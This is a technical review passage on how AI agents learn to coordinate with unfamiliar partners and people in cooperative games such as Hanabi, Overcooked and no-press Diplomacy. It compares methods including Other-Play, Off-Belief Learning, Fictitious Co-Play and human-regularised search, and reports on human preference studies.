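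The shuffling also doesn't affect the choice between hinting ranks and hinting colours. Ranks have a fixed order and colours don't, so no symmetry of Hanabi swaps one for the other. In the 2021 experiments, Other-Play agents consistently learned to use rank hints to tell a partner to play a card. They averaged only 4.1 points when paired with an agent that used colour hints for this.

Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) proved in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that several incompatible policies can all be optimal under Other-Play's objective, and that the method has no consistent way to choose among them. A shared tie-breaking rule would fix this, but it would be an arbitrary agreement of the kind zero-shot coordination was meant to do without. They therefore concluded that the formal problem had not captured the aims of zero-shot coordination.

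### Off-Belief Learning

Off-Belief Learning removes private meanings by changing how an agent interprets its partner's past actions. The agent learns to treat those actions as if they had come from a fixed policy that everyone knows. At the first level, this policy acts at random. A random player's hint that a card is green still shows that the card is green, but not that the player wanted the card played.

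Training works like this:

1. The designers train a belief model, a network that guesses the hidden cards in a player's hand from what the player has seen. It learns from games between random players.
2. When the agent considers a move, the program draws a possible hand from the belief model and sets up an imaginary game with it.
3. It makes the move in this imaginary game, and lets the partner reply with the policy that is being trained.
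4. The result of the imaginary game, not the real one, determines how training adjusts the agent's estimate of the move's value.

Suppose the partner has begun to hint "green" only for playable cards. At the start of a game, three of the ten green cards are 1s, so in the imaginary games a card hinted as green is playable about 30% of the time. Playing it usually fails, so the agent doesn't learn to treat the hint as a sign that the card is playable.

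The agent treats past actions as random but expects future ones to be sensible. In the game with the pet, Bob therefore learns nothing from the light and thinks a cat and a dog equally likely. A guess would earn 0 on average, so he takes the half point. Alice can foresee this, so she expects 0.5 from using the light, compared with 1 from ending the game. She expects a total of 5 from removing the barrier, because she can count on Bob to use what he sees. In an older approach, called a cognitive hierarchy, the agent expects its partner's future actions to be random too, so Alice ends the game at once for 1 point.

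The designers can then repeat the process, so that a level-2 agent interprets past actions as if a level-1 player had taken them. A level-1 player gives useful facts and avoids bad moves, so the level-2 agent can read some extra meaning into a hint. That meaning follows from an earlier, known policy instead of an accident of training. Hu and colleagues (2021) proved that each level has a single solution in theory, so separate training runs should agree without a list of symmetries.

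They report these average scores for two-player Hanabi. The human model is a program that imitates games people played online.

| Agent | With itself | With separately trained agents | With an agent that signals by rank | With an agent that signals by colour | With a human model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 24.0 | 2.5 | 7.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Other-Play | 24.1 | 21.8 | 22.8 | 4.1 | 8.6 |
| Off-Belief, level 1 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 10.8 | 13.2 | 13.6 |
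| Off-Belief, level 2 | 23.4 | 23.2 | 16.0 | 18.7 | 16.0 |
| Off-Belief, level 4 | 24.1 | 23.8 | 14.5 | 21.8 | 16.8 |

(The rank-signalling agent was itself trained by Other-Play, which explains Other-Play's high score with it.)

The level-1 agent scores almost 21 without any conventions. It knows both the colour and the rank of more than 60% of the cards it plays, and when it knows only the rank, the card is generally safe to play whatever its colour. SAD, which invents conventions, scores about three points more than this agent when its partner knows them. When the partner was trained separately, SAD scores more than 18 points less than the level-1 agents. An agent that will mostly play with strangers is clearly better off without such conventions.

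Off-Belief Learning assumes that players take turns. In a one-step game where both players act at once, like the lever game, the agent has no past actions to reinterpret, so the method is identical to self-play. Designers can work around this by treating one player as moving first, but the order may change the policy, so separate designers would have to agree on it.

Conventions return at the higher levels, and an outsider can follow them only by reasoning from the same starting point. Between levels 2 and 4, the agent's score with the colour-signalling partner rose by three points, while its score with the rank-signalling partner fell. The agent also can't pick up a convention that its partner introduces during a game, which people can do with each other.

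The last column of the table is encouraging, but no agent in this experiment played with a person, and the human model was not available to other researchers. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) has since provided standard human-like partners for such comparisons. Its baselines include Off-Belief Learning and an agent built on the language model DeepSeek-R1.

### Ordinary self-play with more randomness

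Separately trained Hanabi agents can work together without a special method. Many training methods give the agent a small bonus for varying its choices, so that it keeps exploring. Forkel and colleagues increased the weight of this bonus from 0.01 to 0.05 in otherwise standard self-play. After training, the agents always took the action they had given the highest probability.

Raising the weight on random choices increased two-player teams' score with separately trained partners from 15.45 to 24.45, while their score with themselves barely changed, from 24.51 to 24.48. In four-player games, the score with separately trained partners rose from 0.31 to 24.10, and the teams' score with themselves hardly fell. This is probably because a private code has to develop from a small accidental bias, and a strong push towards random choices removes that bias before the partner can adapt to it. For the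 simplified case where the policy is a table and not a neural network, the researchers proved that enough randomness leads every training run to the same policy, which treats symmetrical options alike.

Randomness can also prevent useful cooperation. In a version of the pet game where removing the barrier loses 8 points, Alice and Bob can still earn 2 points overall by removing it, compared with 1 for ending the game. But Alice can't rely on Bob to name the pet he sees if his actions are partly random, so she learns to end the game. In Yokai, another cooperative game, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the agents became too random to play well.

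These results concern partners trained the same way. If every run ends at the same policy, agents from different runs will respond correctly to one another's signals, but that policy may still use signals a person doesn't know.

### Why competition is safer

Chess programs that learn by self-play cope with strange opponents without any of these repairs. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side gains what the other loses, an optimal policy does at least as well against any other opponent as it is guaranteed to do against the strongest one. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who picks each option at random with equal probability breaks even on average against anybody. If self-play finds such a policy, the agent has this guarantee without needing to understand its opponent.

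An optimal policy in a cooperative game does not guarantee a good score with every partner. In the game with ten identical levers, always pulling lever 4 is optimal because it scores 1 with a partner who does the same, but it scores 0 with a partner who always pulls lever 7. No policy can guarantee an average score above 0.1, because every policy pulls at least one lever no more than a tenth of the time, and the partner might always pull that lever.

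Self-play can fail at cooperation even when the partners train together. Bard and colleagues describe a state in which no player tries to communicate through hints and everyone ignores the hints they receive. A player who starts to communicate gains nothing because nobody listens, and a player who starts to listen also gains nothing. Training that changes one player at a time may never leave this state.

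But the guarantee for competitive games requires optimal play, which self-play may not reach. OpenAI Five hadn't reached it, since its successor nearly always beat it. The guarantee also covers only the result, so the play can still baffle an opponent, as it baffled OG.

### How much the partners depend on each other

Dota 2 teams compete with each other, but the players on each team cooperate. If the argument about cooperation holds, OpenAI Five should have had trouble with human teammates, yet it coped surprisingly well.

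The reason may be that teammates in Dota 2 depend less on reading each other than partners in Hanabi do. As a rough model, suppose that a share *c* of a team's score depends on partners reading each other correctly, which they do with probability *p*. The team then keeps 1 − *c* + *cp* of the score it would get with perfect understanding. If partners misread half of each other's actions, a team with *c* = 0.1 keeps 95% of that score and a team with *c* = 0.9 keeps 55%. An agent that is equally hard to read in both games could therefore look like a good teammate only in Dota 2.

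Hanabi is near the high end of this scale. Players depend on their partners for most of what they know about their own cards, and a few misread hints can end the game. Siu and colleagues caution against generalising from Hanabi for this reason. In Dota 2, a hero can collect gold or damage a tower whether or not its teammates know why it is there. The teammates can also see much of what the hero does, and if they misjudge a move, they can often change course a few seconds later. Overcooked varies with the kitchen, from *Forced Coordination*, where every soup takes both cooks, to layouts where one cook can do much of the work.

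This explanation fits what happened, but the few published impressions from OpenAI Five's human teammates can't confirm it. Both teams in the exhibition match were mixed, so a mixed team was bound to win however badly its members understood each other. To measure how much any private conventions hurt mixed teams, OpenAI could have compared a team of four agents and one person with a team of four agents and a weakened copy that was individually no better than that person. If the team with the copy won more often, the difference would be due to coordination.

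### Language models as partners

A language model has learned from a vast amount of text in which people use and discuss conventions, so it doesn't have to invent them from nothing. We might therefore expect it to be a better partner for strangers. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with nine small games, including the one with the cat and the dog.

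Pairs of different models scored far below the 5 points they could have had in this game by removing the barrier. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, acknowledged in its written reasoning that there was no real ground for preferring either code, but still decided that the light should mean "cat". GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called "dog" the natural reading. Some models turned on the light whichever animal they saw, so the signal carried no information.

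Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy didn't help. GPT-5.2 then removed the barrier in only about 5% of cases, down from about 75%, and otherwise turned on the light for both animals. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually made the safe choice in the original game. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the barrier more often with more reasoning, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so far less often than GPT-5.2.

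Names and labels gave the models something to agree on, but also more ways to disagree. When Hayler and colleagues had models write programs to play the game, many put the options in alphabetical order and matched "cat" with "on". Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, which matched "cat" with "off". In German the animals' order is reversed, because *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat). In another game, one lever paid slightly more than the others and a different lever was marked with a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever that paid more.

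Familiar human reasoning sometimes helped. In a game that depended on interpreting hints, models matched human scores and used the same strategies as people when they chose their moves directly. In a small version of Hanabi, though, a common failure occurred when the model receiving a hint relied on a convention from the human game, that every hinted card will eventually be played, but the model giving the hint did not.

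*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) found no such collapse in full Hanabi. Teams of o4-mini models averaged 11.3 points and teams of Grok-3-mini models averaged 14.9. When one Grok-3-mini joined a team of o4-minis, the score was between those two averages. Perhaps these models depend mostly on the literal meaning of hints and so have few private signals to lose. But the researchers tested only this combination of models, and they let teams keep their points after losing all three lives, which hides part of the damage a misreading does.

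Hayler and colleagues also added a short rule to both players' instructions, telling them to avoid any action that depends on a convention they could swap for an equivalent one. This is much the same idea as Other-Play, put into words. With this rule, the models consistently removed the barrier. GPT-5.2 had fewer coordination failures in five of the nine games, and Grok 4.1 Fast had fewer in six. But in games where the players had time to establish a convention during play, the rule made them too cautious to form one, and they kept taking the safe option.

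## Compatibility with human play: human data or varied partners

An agent can avoid private codes and still be a poor partner, because people are slow, make mistakes and have their own habits. An agent is compatible with human play if it does well with people as they are. In the notation used for cross-play, its compatibility is the average of *J*(π, *h*), where π is the agent's policy and *h* ranges over the people it might play with.

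A compatible agent doesn't have to play like a person. A program that copies human games also copies the mistakes in them. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that programs that imitate experts are often much weaker than the experts. In a cooking game, for example, two hesitant players may well deliver less soup than one hesitant player with a partner who adapts to them.

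People don't have to understand an agent for it to be compatible with them. An agent that takes on whatever job is left might raise the score without its partner noticing why. People can also understand some of an agent's behaviour when it doesn't adapt to them. In the *Cramped Room* kitchen of Overcooked, Carroll and colleagues saw self-play agents keep carrying soup out by one route, even when a person was standing in the way. People learned to predict this and stepped aside, but they had to do all the adapting.

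### Overcooked with copies, models and people

Carroll and colleagues tested whether an agent that learns about people makes a better partner than one that learns only from other agents. They trained one agent by self-play and another by population-based training, in which three agents trained with one another and the program repeatedly replaced the weakest with an altered copy of the strongest. For a third, human-aware agent, they recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and used half of them to train a human model. The agent then trained with this model, but in most kitchens it trained with itself first, because otherwise it tended to let the model do all the work. The researchers used the other half of the recordings to train a separate human model for testing.

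The tests used five kitchens. One, *Asymmetric Advantages*, was designed around a division of labour. It puts the cooks in separate rooms, one with a short walk to the ingredients and the other with a short walk to the serving area. Another, *Coordination Ring*, was designed around a shared path, a narrow loop where the cooks block each other unless both go the same way round.

The self-play and population-trained agents did extremely well with copies of themselves, but with the test model they struggled to match a program that only imitated people. The human-aware agent did much better. Human slowness lowers any team's score, but it can't explain why the first two agents did so poorly with the test model, because an agent trained with that model itself scored far higher.

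Next, 60 people recruited online each played all five kitchens with one of the three agents. The human-aware agent scored highest in three kitchens and about the same as the best alternative in the other two. In some kitchens, it did better with a person than two people did together. Overall, its lead was statistically significant over both the self-play agent (*p* = .01) and the population-trained agent. But Carroll and colleagues had excluded 41 games in which people did nothing, stopped early or got in the agent's way, apparently to see how it would react. With those games included, the lead over self-play just missed significance (*p* = .06). This weaker result also matters, because real users sometimes test an agent's limits.

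In *Asymmetric Advantages*, the self-play agent used only the top pot, so when the human filled the bottom pot instead, it stood waiting for a soup that nobody was making. In *Coordination Ring*, it played as if everyone would go round in one direction, and kept colliding with the human until the human gave way. The human-aware agent used both pots and usually followed the person's choice of direction when carrying onions, though it kept to the shorter path when fetching soup.

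The human-aware agent's advantage was smaller with people than with the test model. Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because people can learn an agent's habits during a game, which a fixed human model can't do. Such learning mainly helps the agents with the most peculiar habits.

A human model can also hurt play if it doesn't match the partner. A planning program that chose its moves using the first human model was paired with the test model, and the two often got stuck repeating the same moves until the game ended. The planner did well when it had the correct model of its partner.

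### Varied partners instead of human data

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their results. Perhaps the human model helped only because it was erratic and exposed the agent to more situations, and its resemblance to people didn't matter. They thought this unlikely, but Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, showed that variety alone can go a long way. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has two stages:

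1. The designers train 32 agents separately by self-play. They save three versions of each: untrained, half-trained (when it earns half its final reward) and fully trained.
2. They freeze all 96 versions and train a new agent to do as well as possible with partners drawn from this pool.

Separately trained partners settle on different conventions, so the new agent can't rely on any one of them. It must also cope with the weaker versions, which stand still, wander or leave jobs half done. Since the partners no longer learn, only the new agent adapts.

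In the human test, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games across the five kitchens, with agents from every training method. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with agents trained by self-play, with a population or with a human model (*p* < .001 in each case). People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to each of these, though only narrowly to the agent trained with a human model (*p* = .047).

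The weaker partners were essential. When Strouse and colleagues trained an agent with only the fully trained versions of its partners, its average fell from 10.6 deliveries to 4.7 when paired with a human model, and from 8.6 to 1.0 when paired with a partner that acted at random. Adding more partners helped less. The agent averaged 8.4 deliveries when trained with four partners, 10.6 with 32 and 10.8 with 128.

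The Fictitious Co-Play agent's behaviour fits these scores. People in the study stood still much of the time, which a self-play agent almost never encounters in training. The Fictitious Co-Play agent moved more than the other agents in every kitchen except *Forced Coordination*, which suggests that people blocked it less often. It also used the two pots about equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

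However, Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games per kitchen and trained the human model on half of that data. The result shows that varied partners can beat a model trained on so little human data, but not that they would beat a good human model. Using varied partners also lets designers avoid the expense and possible privacy problems of collecting human data.

Several later methods try to make the partners differ in more useful ways. Any-Play (Lucas and Allen, 2022) gives the training partner a random code that selects a playing style, and rewards it for making the styles distinguishable. The agent can't see the code, so it has to learn to play with every style. Hidden-Utility Self-Play, the method in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), gives partners hidden preferences. In one kitchen, a partner might gain 5 points, lose 5 or get nothing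 for picking up a soup. A partner that loses points will tend to leave the soup for someone else, as a person with a favourite job might. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trains each new partner to follow a convention that clashes with those of earlier partners. In simulation, the resulting agent beat one trained on human data in most kitchens.

Simulations can't settle the dispute, though. *Assuming Humans Are Biased* compared the paths that human models and real players took in three kitchens and found that the models covered only part of what people did. An agent might therefore do well with a model and badly with a person who does something the model never does.

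### New partners in new kitchens

Most of these agents trained and played in the same kitchen. In 2019, Carroll and colleagues had suggested training one agent on arbitrary kitchens, thinking this might push self-play towards the more general habits people use. Cross-environment Cooperation, a 2025 method, did this. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) then found that agents trained this way still have private conventions. In one *Counter Circuit* situation, where a cook holding an onion stands just below a pot, some of the agents tended to walk left, while others moved up to use the pot.

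Zhang and colleagues therefore varied both the kitchens and the partners. They trained a group of self-play agents on many generated kitchens, saved early, middle and late versions of each, and trained a new agent with all of these versions as partners. The new agent also had to predict the next state of the kitchen, which it could do well only by anticipating its partner's actions.

They compared it with five other agents by having 73 people play a short game with each, in either *Coordination Ring* or *Counter Circuit*. The new agent had the highest average score, although, unlike four of the others, it had never trained in these kitchens. People also rated it as more adaptive, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way. None of the six agents had trained on human data, so this result shows which kind of variety works best but doesn't test whether variety works better than human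 data.

More variety among training partners doesn't always make an agent better at playing with people. Zhang and colleagues measured how differently the partners in each training pool acted in the same situation. The pool made of clashing conventions scored 0.43 and their own pool scored 0.30, but their agent did better with people. They had also changed other things, so the difference can't be attributed to the kitchens alone.

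Their agent also adjusts to its partner's skill. In one situation in *Coordination Ring*, the upper pot needs one more onion and the nearer, right-hand pot needs two. With a well-trained partner, the agent tends to put its onion in the nearer pot, presumably because that partner will add the last onion. With a weak partner, it usually puts the onion in the upper pot, so that at least one soup starts cooking.

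*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) also supports training with imperfect partners. It describes a test with 40 people that measured collisions per delivery and how fluent the teamwork felt to participants. It concludes that practising with partners that fall short in varied ways prepares an agent for people too. Harder kitchens are still a problem. *OvercookedV2* (2025) reports that Fictitious Co-Play agents kept a positive average score with unfamiliar agents in these kitchens, but scored far less than self-play agents do with their own partners.

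How well training with varied partners works probably depends on how many conventions a game allows. *Coordination Ring* has essentially two, clockwise and anticlockwise, and 32 partners will almost certainly include both. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2022) gives language as the opposite extreme. Agents that invent their own language would almost certainly never arrive at English, however long they trained.

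### Staying close to human play

In games with many conventions, designers can use human data to keep a strong agent near the conventions people already have. Jacob and colleagues call their method piKL. It starts from an anchor policy τ, a program trained to imitate human games, and then looks for the policy π that maximises

∑ π(*a*) *Q*(*a*) − λ ∑ π(*a*) ln( π(*a*) / τ(*a*) )

*Q*(*a*) is the result the agent expects from action *a*, so the first sum is its expected result. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when the agent plays exactly like the anchor. The number λ sets the size of the penalty for moving away. The best policy then gives each action a probability proportional to

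τ(*a*) · exp( *Q*(*a*) / λ )

Suppose that people give hint A 60% of the time in a Hanabi position and hint B 1% of the time. The agent expects 20 points after A and 20.5 after B. With λ = 2, A is 60 × exp(−0.25) ≈ 47 times as likely as B, so the agent almost always gives up half a point to do what people expect. With λ = 0.1, B is about 2.5 times as likely as A. If A were a serious mistake, with an expected score ten points below B's instead of half a point, the agent would prefer B even with λ = 2. The penalty therefore matters most when the options have nearly equal expected scores, as they usually do when the choice is between two conventions.

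Bakhtin and colleagues tested this in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. They used the version without talking, where players can cooperate only through their moves, such as supporting a neighbour's army. Their agent, Diplodocus, learned by self-play with the penalty built in. An earlier agent, DORA, had learned by self-play from scratch and was superhuman in a two-player version of the game.

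In 200 games, each with one agent and six people, two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26% of the available score. Seven equal players would get about 14% each. DORA got 13% and ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games. An agent trained simply to respond to imitated humans got 23%. The standard errors were three to four percentage points, so the results don't establish that Diplodocus was better than this agent or the best people, but its lead over DORA is large. Three expert players then reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and each chose a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

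In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) had about 240,000 online Hanabi games to learn from. An agent trained with a human model can learn odd moves that happen to make the model play better, and they wanted to prevent this. Two copies of their basic human model averaged 19.7 points together, while an agent trained freely with that model got 23.2. They suspected that some of this gain came from exploiting the model's flaws. They used the piKL penalty to build human models of different strengths, to train their own agent with those models, and to search for moves during play.

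Fifty-six testers each played one game with this agent, one with the freely trained agent and one with a human expert, without knowing which was which. A game scored zero if the players lost all three lives.

| Testers | With a human expert | With the freely trained agent | With the piKL agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.5 | 16.7 | 17.2 |
| 17 beginners | 9.1 | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.6 | 19.5 | 18.5 |
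| 14 experts | 23.1 | 16.9 | 19.3 |

Both agents averaged higher than the human experts when playing with strangers, mostly because the experts did badly with weaker players. Experts paired with other experts were far ahead, probably because they shared a few well-known sets of conventions. Knowing a convention evidently makes someone a better partner only for people who know it too.

The penalty itself made little difference. In a second experiment, experts played repeatedly with both agents. They averaged 22.2 points with the piKL agent and 21.2 with the other, and got perfect scores in 32% and 23% of games, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant (*p* = .097 and .058). The results support training on a large amount of human data more clearly than they support the penalty.

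### The stronger engine as the worse teammate

A partner's skill matters as well as its conventions. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) studied two forms of team chess in which a strong program shares one side with a weak one. In the tag-team game, a coin toss before each move decides which of them plays it. In "hand and brain", the strong player names a type of piece and the weak player chooses the move. The weak player was Maia, a program that imitates online players at about the 20th percentile of skill.

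The standard strong partner was Leela, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Hamade and colleagues built three alternatives. Tree searches ahead guided only by Maia. Expector estimates what the other players are likely to do next and picks the move with the best average outcome. Attuned is Leela with further training in the team games.

All three beat Leela in both team games, though all were much weaker at ordinary chess. Expector's team took 66% of the points in the tag-team game, but Expector alone took only 14% against Leela. Tree's team took 60% in hand and brain, but Tree alone took less than 1%. Putting Maia itself in the strong player's role did not produce the same advantage, so being weaker does not by itself explain the wins.

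In the tag-team games between Expector and Leela, Expector's moves lowered its side's winning chances by an average of 1.37 percentage points, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. But Expector's Maia partner lost 3.37 points per move, while Leela's lost 4.21. This suggests that Expector played slightly worse so that its weaker partner could do better. Part of the gap between the two Maias exists because Expector was also good at setting problems for the opposing Maia.

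Hamade and colleagues cite the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, who often picks a move that isn't the best but suits his partner when he is the brain for a weaker player. They propose calling a move interpretable if a weaker player can follow it up effectively. This tests compatibility rather than understanding, because someone can find a good next move without knowing what the previous one was for. Their experiments also used Maia instead of people, and all three agents had been built around Maia.

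### Telling the agent which convention to use

People who start working together often agree on how to do it. Hu and Sadigh (2023), in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, let a person reach such an agreement with an agent before it trains. In their example game, Say-Select, five balls lie on a table, some worth +1 and the others −1. Alice can see the values, but Bob can't. She says a number from 1 to 5, and Bob either picks up a ball or ends the game. Each ball he picks up goes back on the table with a value of −1.

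Most people would have Bob take the ball whose number Alice says, and stop when she repeats a number. But a learning algorithm can do equally well with any of the 120 ways to match five numbers to five balls. If 32 training partners each settled on one at random, there would be only a 23% chance that any of them used the one most people would choose. An agent that had practised with all 32 might still work out a person's code during play, but Hu and Sadigh expect this to take many games, and the person may be changing their own play at the same time.

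Their solution is to write an instruction such as "Select the same number as Alice". A language model then estimates how well each possible action fits the instruction, and these estimates replace the human anchor policy in a penalty like piKL's. The agent still learns from the score, since the language model can't play well by itself. One model with about 6 billion parameters could follow the instruction but couldn't work out when Bob should stop.

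In Hanabi, different instructions produced agents that were equally strong but played differently. People did significantly better with an agent when they knew its instruction. This gain comes from the person's mental model, because the agent plays the same way whether or not its partner has read the instruction. The method needs no data from human games, but someone has to be able to describe both the convention and the available actions in words, which is easy for "play your newest card" but hard for the joint angles of a robot arm.

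### What is lost by playing like people

An agent that stays close to human play may never show people anything new. If OpenAI Five had trained with a strong penalty for unusual play, it would probably have saved its buybacks as people do, and nobody would have seen whether constant buybacks could work. After AlphaGo, professional players adopted some opening moves from Go programs, and the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's games learned to find more of its moves.

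The piKL formula shows how much better an unusual move has to be. If the agent always plays the action with the highest probability, it chooses a rare move over a common one only when the rare move's expected result is higher by more than

λ · ln( τ(common) / τ(rare) )

If people play one move half the time and another once in 10,000 times, the natural logarithm of the ratio is about 8.5. With λ = 0.1, which Hu, Wu and colleagues used to train their Hanabi agent, the rare move must be worth at least 0.85 points more. A brilliant move can meet this threshold, but a small improvement that people have never tried usually won't, even if it would add up over many games.

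A program can play more like a human without playing worse. Jacob and colleagues added search to programs that imitate human chess and Go players. When they kept the search moderately close to the imitator's policy, the combined program was stronger than the imitator and also predicted human moves better, because good players think ahead too. For chess players rated around 1900, accuracy rose from 53.2% to 54.3%, but it fell to 52.4% when they let the search move further from that policy.

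The human data that anchors an agent can also go out of date. Jacob and colleagues trained their Go model on professional games from 1900 to 2014, before AlphaGo. An agent tied to those games would avoid moves that today's players consider normal, so designers would need to keep collecting games as human play changes.

The Fictitious Co-Play results show that agents can be compatible with people without resembling them. Even human-regularised agents can have some freedom to depart from human play. When Diplodocus plans, it models the other players as varying in how closely they follow human habits, but for most of the game its own penalty for departing from those habits is up to a thousand times smaller than the one it sets for them. On the opening turn it uses a larger penalty, so that it starts the way people do.

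Copying a machine's ideas is also not always useful. Hamade and colleagues note that chess players often adopt a move an engine recommends and then find they can't follow it up. A teammate has no time to study a new idea during a game, so an agent could reasonably keep to familiar play then and save its unusual ideas for practice.

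## Team score and the partner's judgement: what the experiments found

People often prefer the agent that scores best with them. In Overcooked, the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered the most soup with human partners, who also liked it best. But experiments in Hanabi show that people's preferences don't always match the scores, so researchers need questionnaires as well.

### Level scores and a clear preference

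Siu and colleagues (2021) had 29 people play Hanabi with two agents. One, SmartBot, follows hand-written rules. The other learned to play by training with Other-Play's shuffled colours. After a practice game, each person played three games with one agent and three with the other, without knowing which was which. They rated 12 statements after each game, such as "I understand the agent's intentions", and at the end they answered eight questions comparing the two agents.

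The researchers expected the learned agent to do better on both team score and the partner's judgement, because it had the best published scores with unfamiliar AI partners. They found no significant difference in team score (*p* = .71), but with only 29 people and highly variable results, the experiment could have missed a moderate advantage for either agent. One person's three-game totals with the two agents differed by 57 points out of a possible 75.

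The opinions were much less ambiguous, with people significantly favouring SmartBot on seven of the eight questions. They preferred playing with it, trusted it more, understood it better and felt that it understood them better. They also thought it was more reliable, played better and had a better grasp of the game. They were divided only on mental effort, partly because some people found the learned agent undemanding once they had stopped trying to work with it. One of them said, "At this point, I don't know what the point is," after the agent had ignored several hints.

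MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where most of the researchers worked, announced that all 29 participants clearly preferred SmartBot. The paper's statistics support a weaker claim, that the answers, taken together, favoured SmartBot.

Some people preferred SmartBot even though they had scored far more with the other agent. Siu and colleagues single out four of them:

| Player | Total with Other-Play | Total with SmartBot | Strength of preference for SmartBot (7 = strongest) |
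|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 35 | 7 |
| B | 68 | 48 | 7 |
| C | 57 | 28 | 7 |
| D | 68 | 54 | 6 |

For comparison, *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) gives an average of 17 points a game for pairs of people on a Hanabi website, or 51 over three games. Players A, C and D played with the Other-Play agent before SmartBot. Scores generally rose in the second set of games, so practice should have raised their SmartBot totals.

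The results from these four people show that a high score doesn't guarantee a high opinion of the agent, but such a small group, picked out for its high scores, can't show that the learned agent was the better partner in general. One reason for the mismatch may be that people don't always credit the agent for the team's success. After a higher-scoring game, participants were more likely to agree that the team was playing well, but their ratings of the agent's own play weren't significantly related to the score. Some may have felt that they had succeeded despite the agent.

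All four players considered themselves experienced, as did most of the sample. Siu and colleagues (2021) compared 19 self-described experts with 10 novices. Both groups gave SmartBot similar ratings, but the experts rated the Other-Play agent lower than the novices did on teamwork, comfort, how well the team was playing, and how well player and agent understood each other. Most of these gaps were larger than one standard deviation. The comparison treated each person's three games as separate observations, which overstates its precision, but gaps this large are unlikely to be pure chance.

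The experts may have misread unusual moves that novices accepted. But experts are also better at recognising bad moves, and an agent that ignores a clear hint may deserve a low rating. The questionnaire can't separate these explanations.

### Eight agents

The 2021 experiment did not show whether people would dislike any learned partner or only Other-Play. Siu, Peña and colleagues tested eight agents with 241 people for *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025). They included SmartBot and Other-Play again, and added a second rule-based agent, HolmesBot, and a bot that chose legal moves at random. The other four were learned agents, one trained by Any-Play and three by different levels of Off-Belief Learning.

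Each person played four games with one agent and four with another, and the first game with each was only a trial. They then rated each agent on six statements about teamwork, trust, predictability and mutual understanding. The researchers added up these answers to get a teamwork rating from 0 to 35. Participants earned a dollar for every point of their average game score, so they had a good reason to try to score well.

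Even so, the score was a poor guide to the rating. Across all eight agents, the correlation was 0.35, but much of this came from the random bot, which did terribly on both measures. Without it, the correlation was 0.20, so differences in score accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings. On the fitted line, five extra points in Hanabi went with one extra point of teamwork rating. The real relationship is probably somewhat stronger, because three games with shuffled decks only roughly measure how well a pair plays together.

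An agent's average score with other kinds of AI agents did not predict how people rated it (*r* = 0.05, not significant). Other-Play and Any-Play had the highest of these scores but got low ratings.

Siu and colleagues (2025) argue that some other measurements from AI-only games predict ratings better than the human team's score does. The variety of an agent's actions, for example, had a correlation of 0.30 with its rating. But each agent has only one value for variety, so with the random bot excluded, this result rests on seven values. The three Off-Belief agents had the three highest values and were also among the best liked, so any other trait that set them apart would have produced a similar correlation. The researchers acknowledge that their measurements overlap too much for a combined analysis to separate them.

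The high ratings for the Off-Belief agents matter more than the correlations because they show that people can like a partner trained by reinforcement learning. In this comparison, the Off-Belief agents had both higher ratings and higher scores with people than the Other-Play and Any-Play agents.

In the 2025 study, participants gave SmartBot and Other-Play similar teamwork ratings. The 2025 paper presents this as support for the 2021 study, but that study found similar team scores and a strong preference for SmartBot. Differences in participants' experience could explain the change. In 2021, 19 of the 29 participants (66%) rated their experience above 5 on a seven-point scale. In 2025, only 93 of the 241 (39%) rated their familiarity with Hanabi at 4 or more. Because novices in 2021 rated the two agents about the same, a sample with many more novices should show a smaller difference.

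That explanation fits, but the 2025 paper doesn't break down the ratings by experience. The researchers could test it with their existing data by checking whether experienced players again rated Other-Play well below SmartBot. The design could also have contributed. In 2021, everyone played with both agents and compared them side by side, which makes small differences easier to notice. In 2025, most people who played with one of the two never played with the other, and someone who had just played four games with the random bot may have rated the next agent generously. The researchers also added Other-Play late, so it had the fewest ratings.

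### The price of a bad discard

In the 2025 games, participants could press a button labelled "Partner's Last Move was Questionable". The researchers deliberately gave no examples of such moves. Separately, they defined two moves that are bad by any short-term standard: discarding a card the player knows is playable, and playing a card the player knows is unplayable.

Discarding a known playable card accounted for 13% of the clicks that followed an agent's discard, and playing a known unplayable card accounted for 43% of those that followed a played card. People evidently notice these moves and object to them, even though each made up about 1% or less of the non-random agents' turns when they played with other AI agents.

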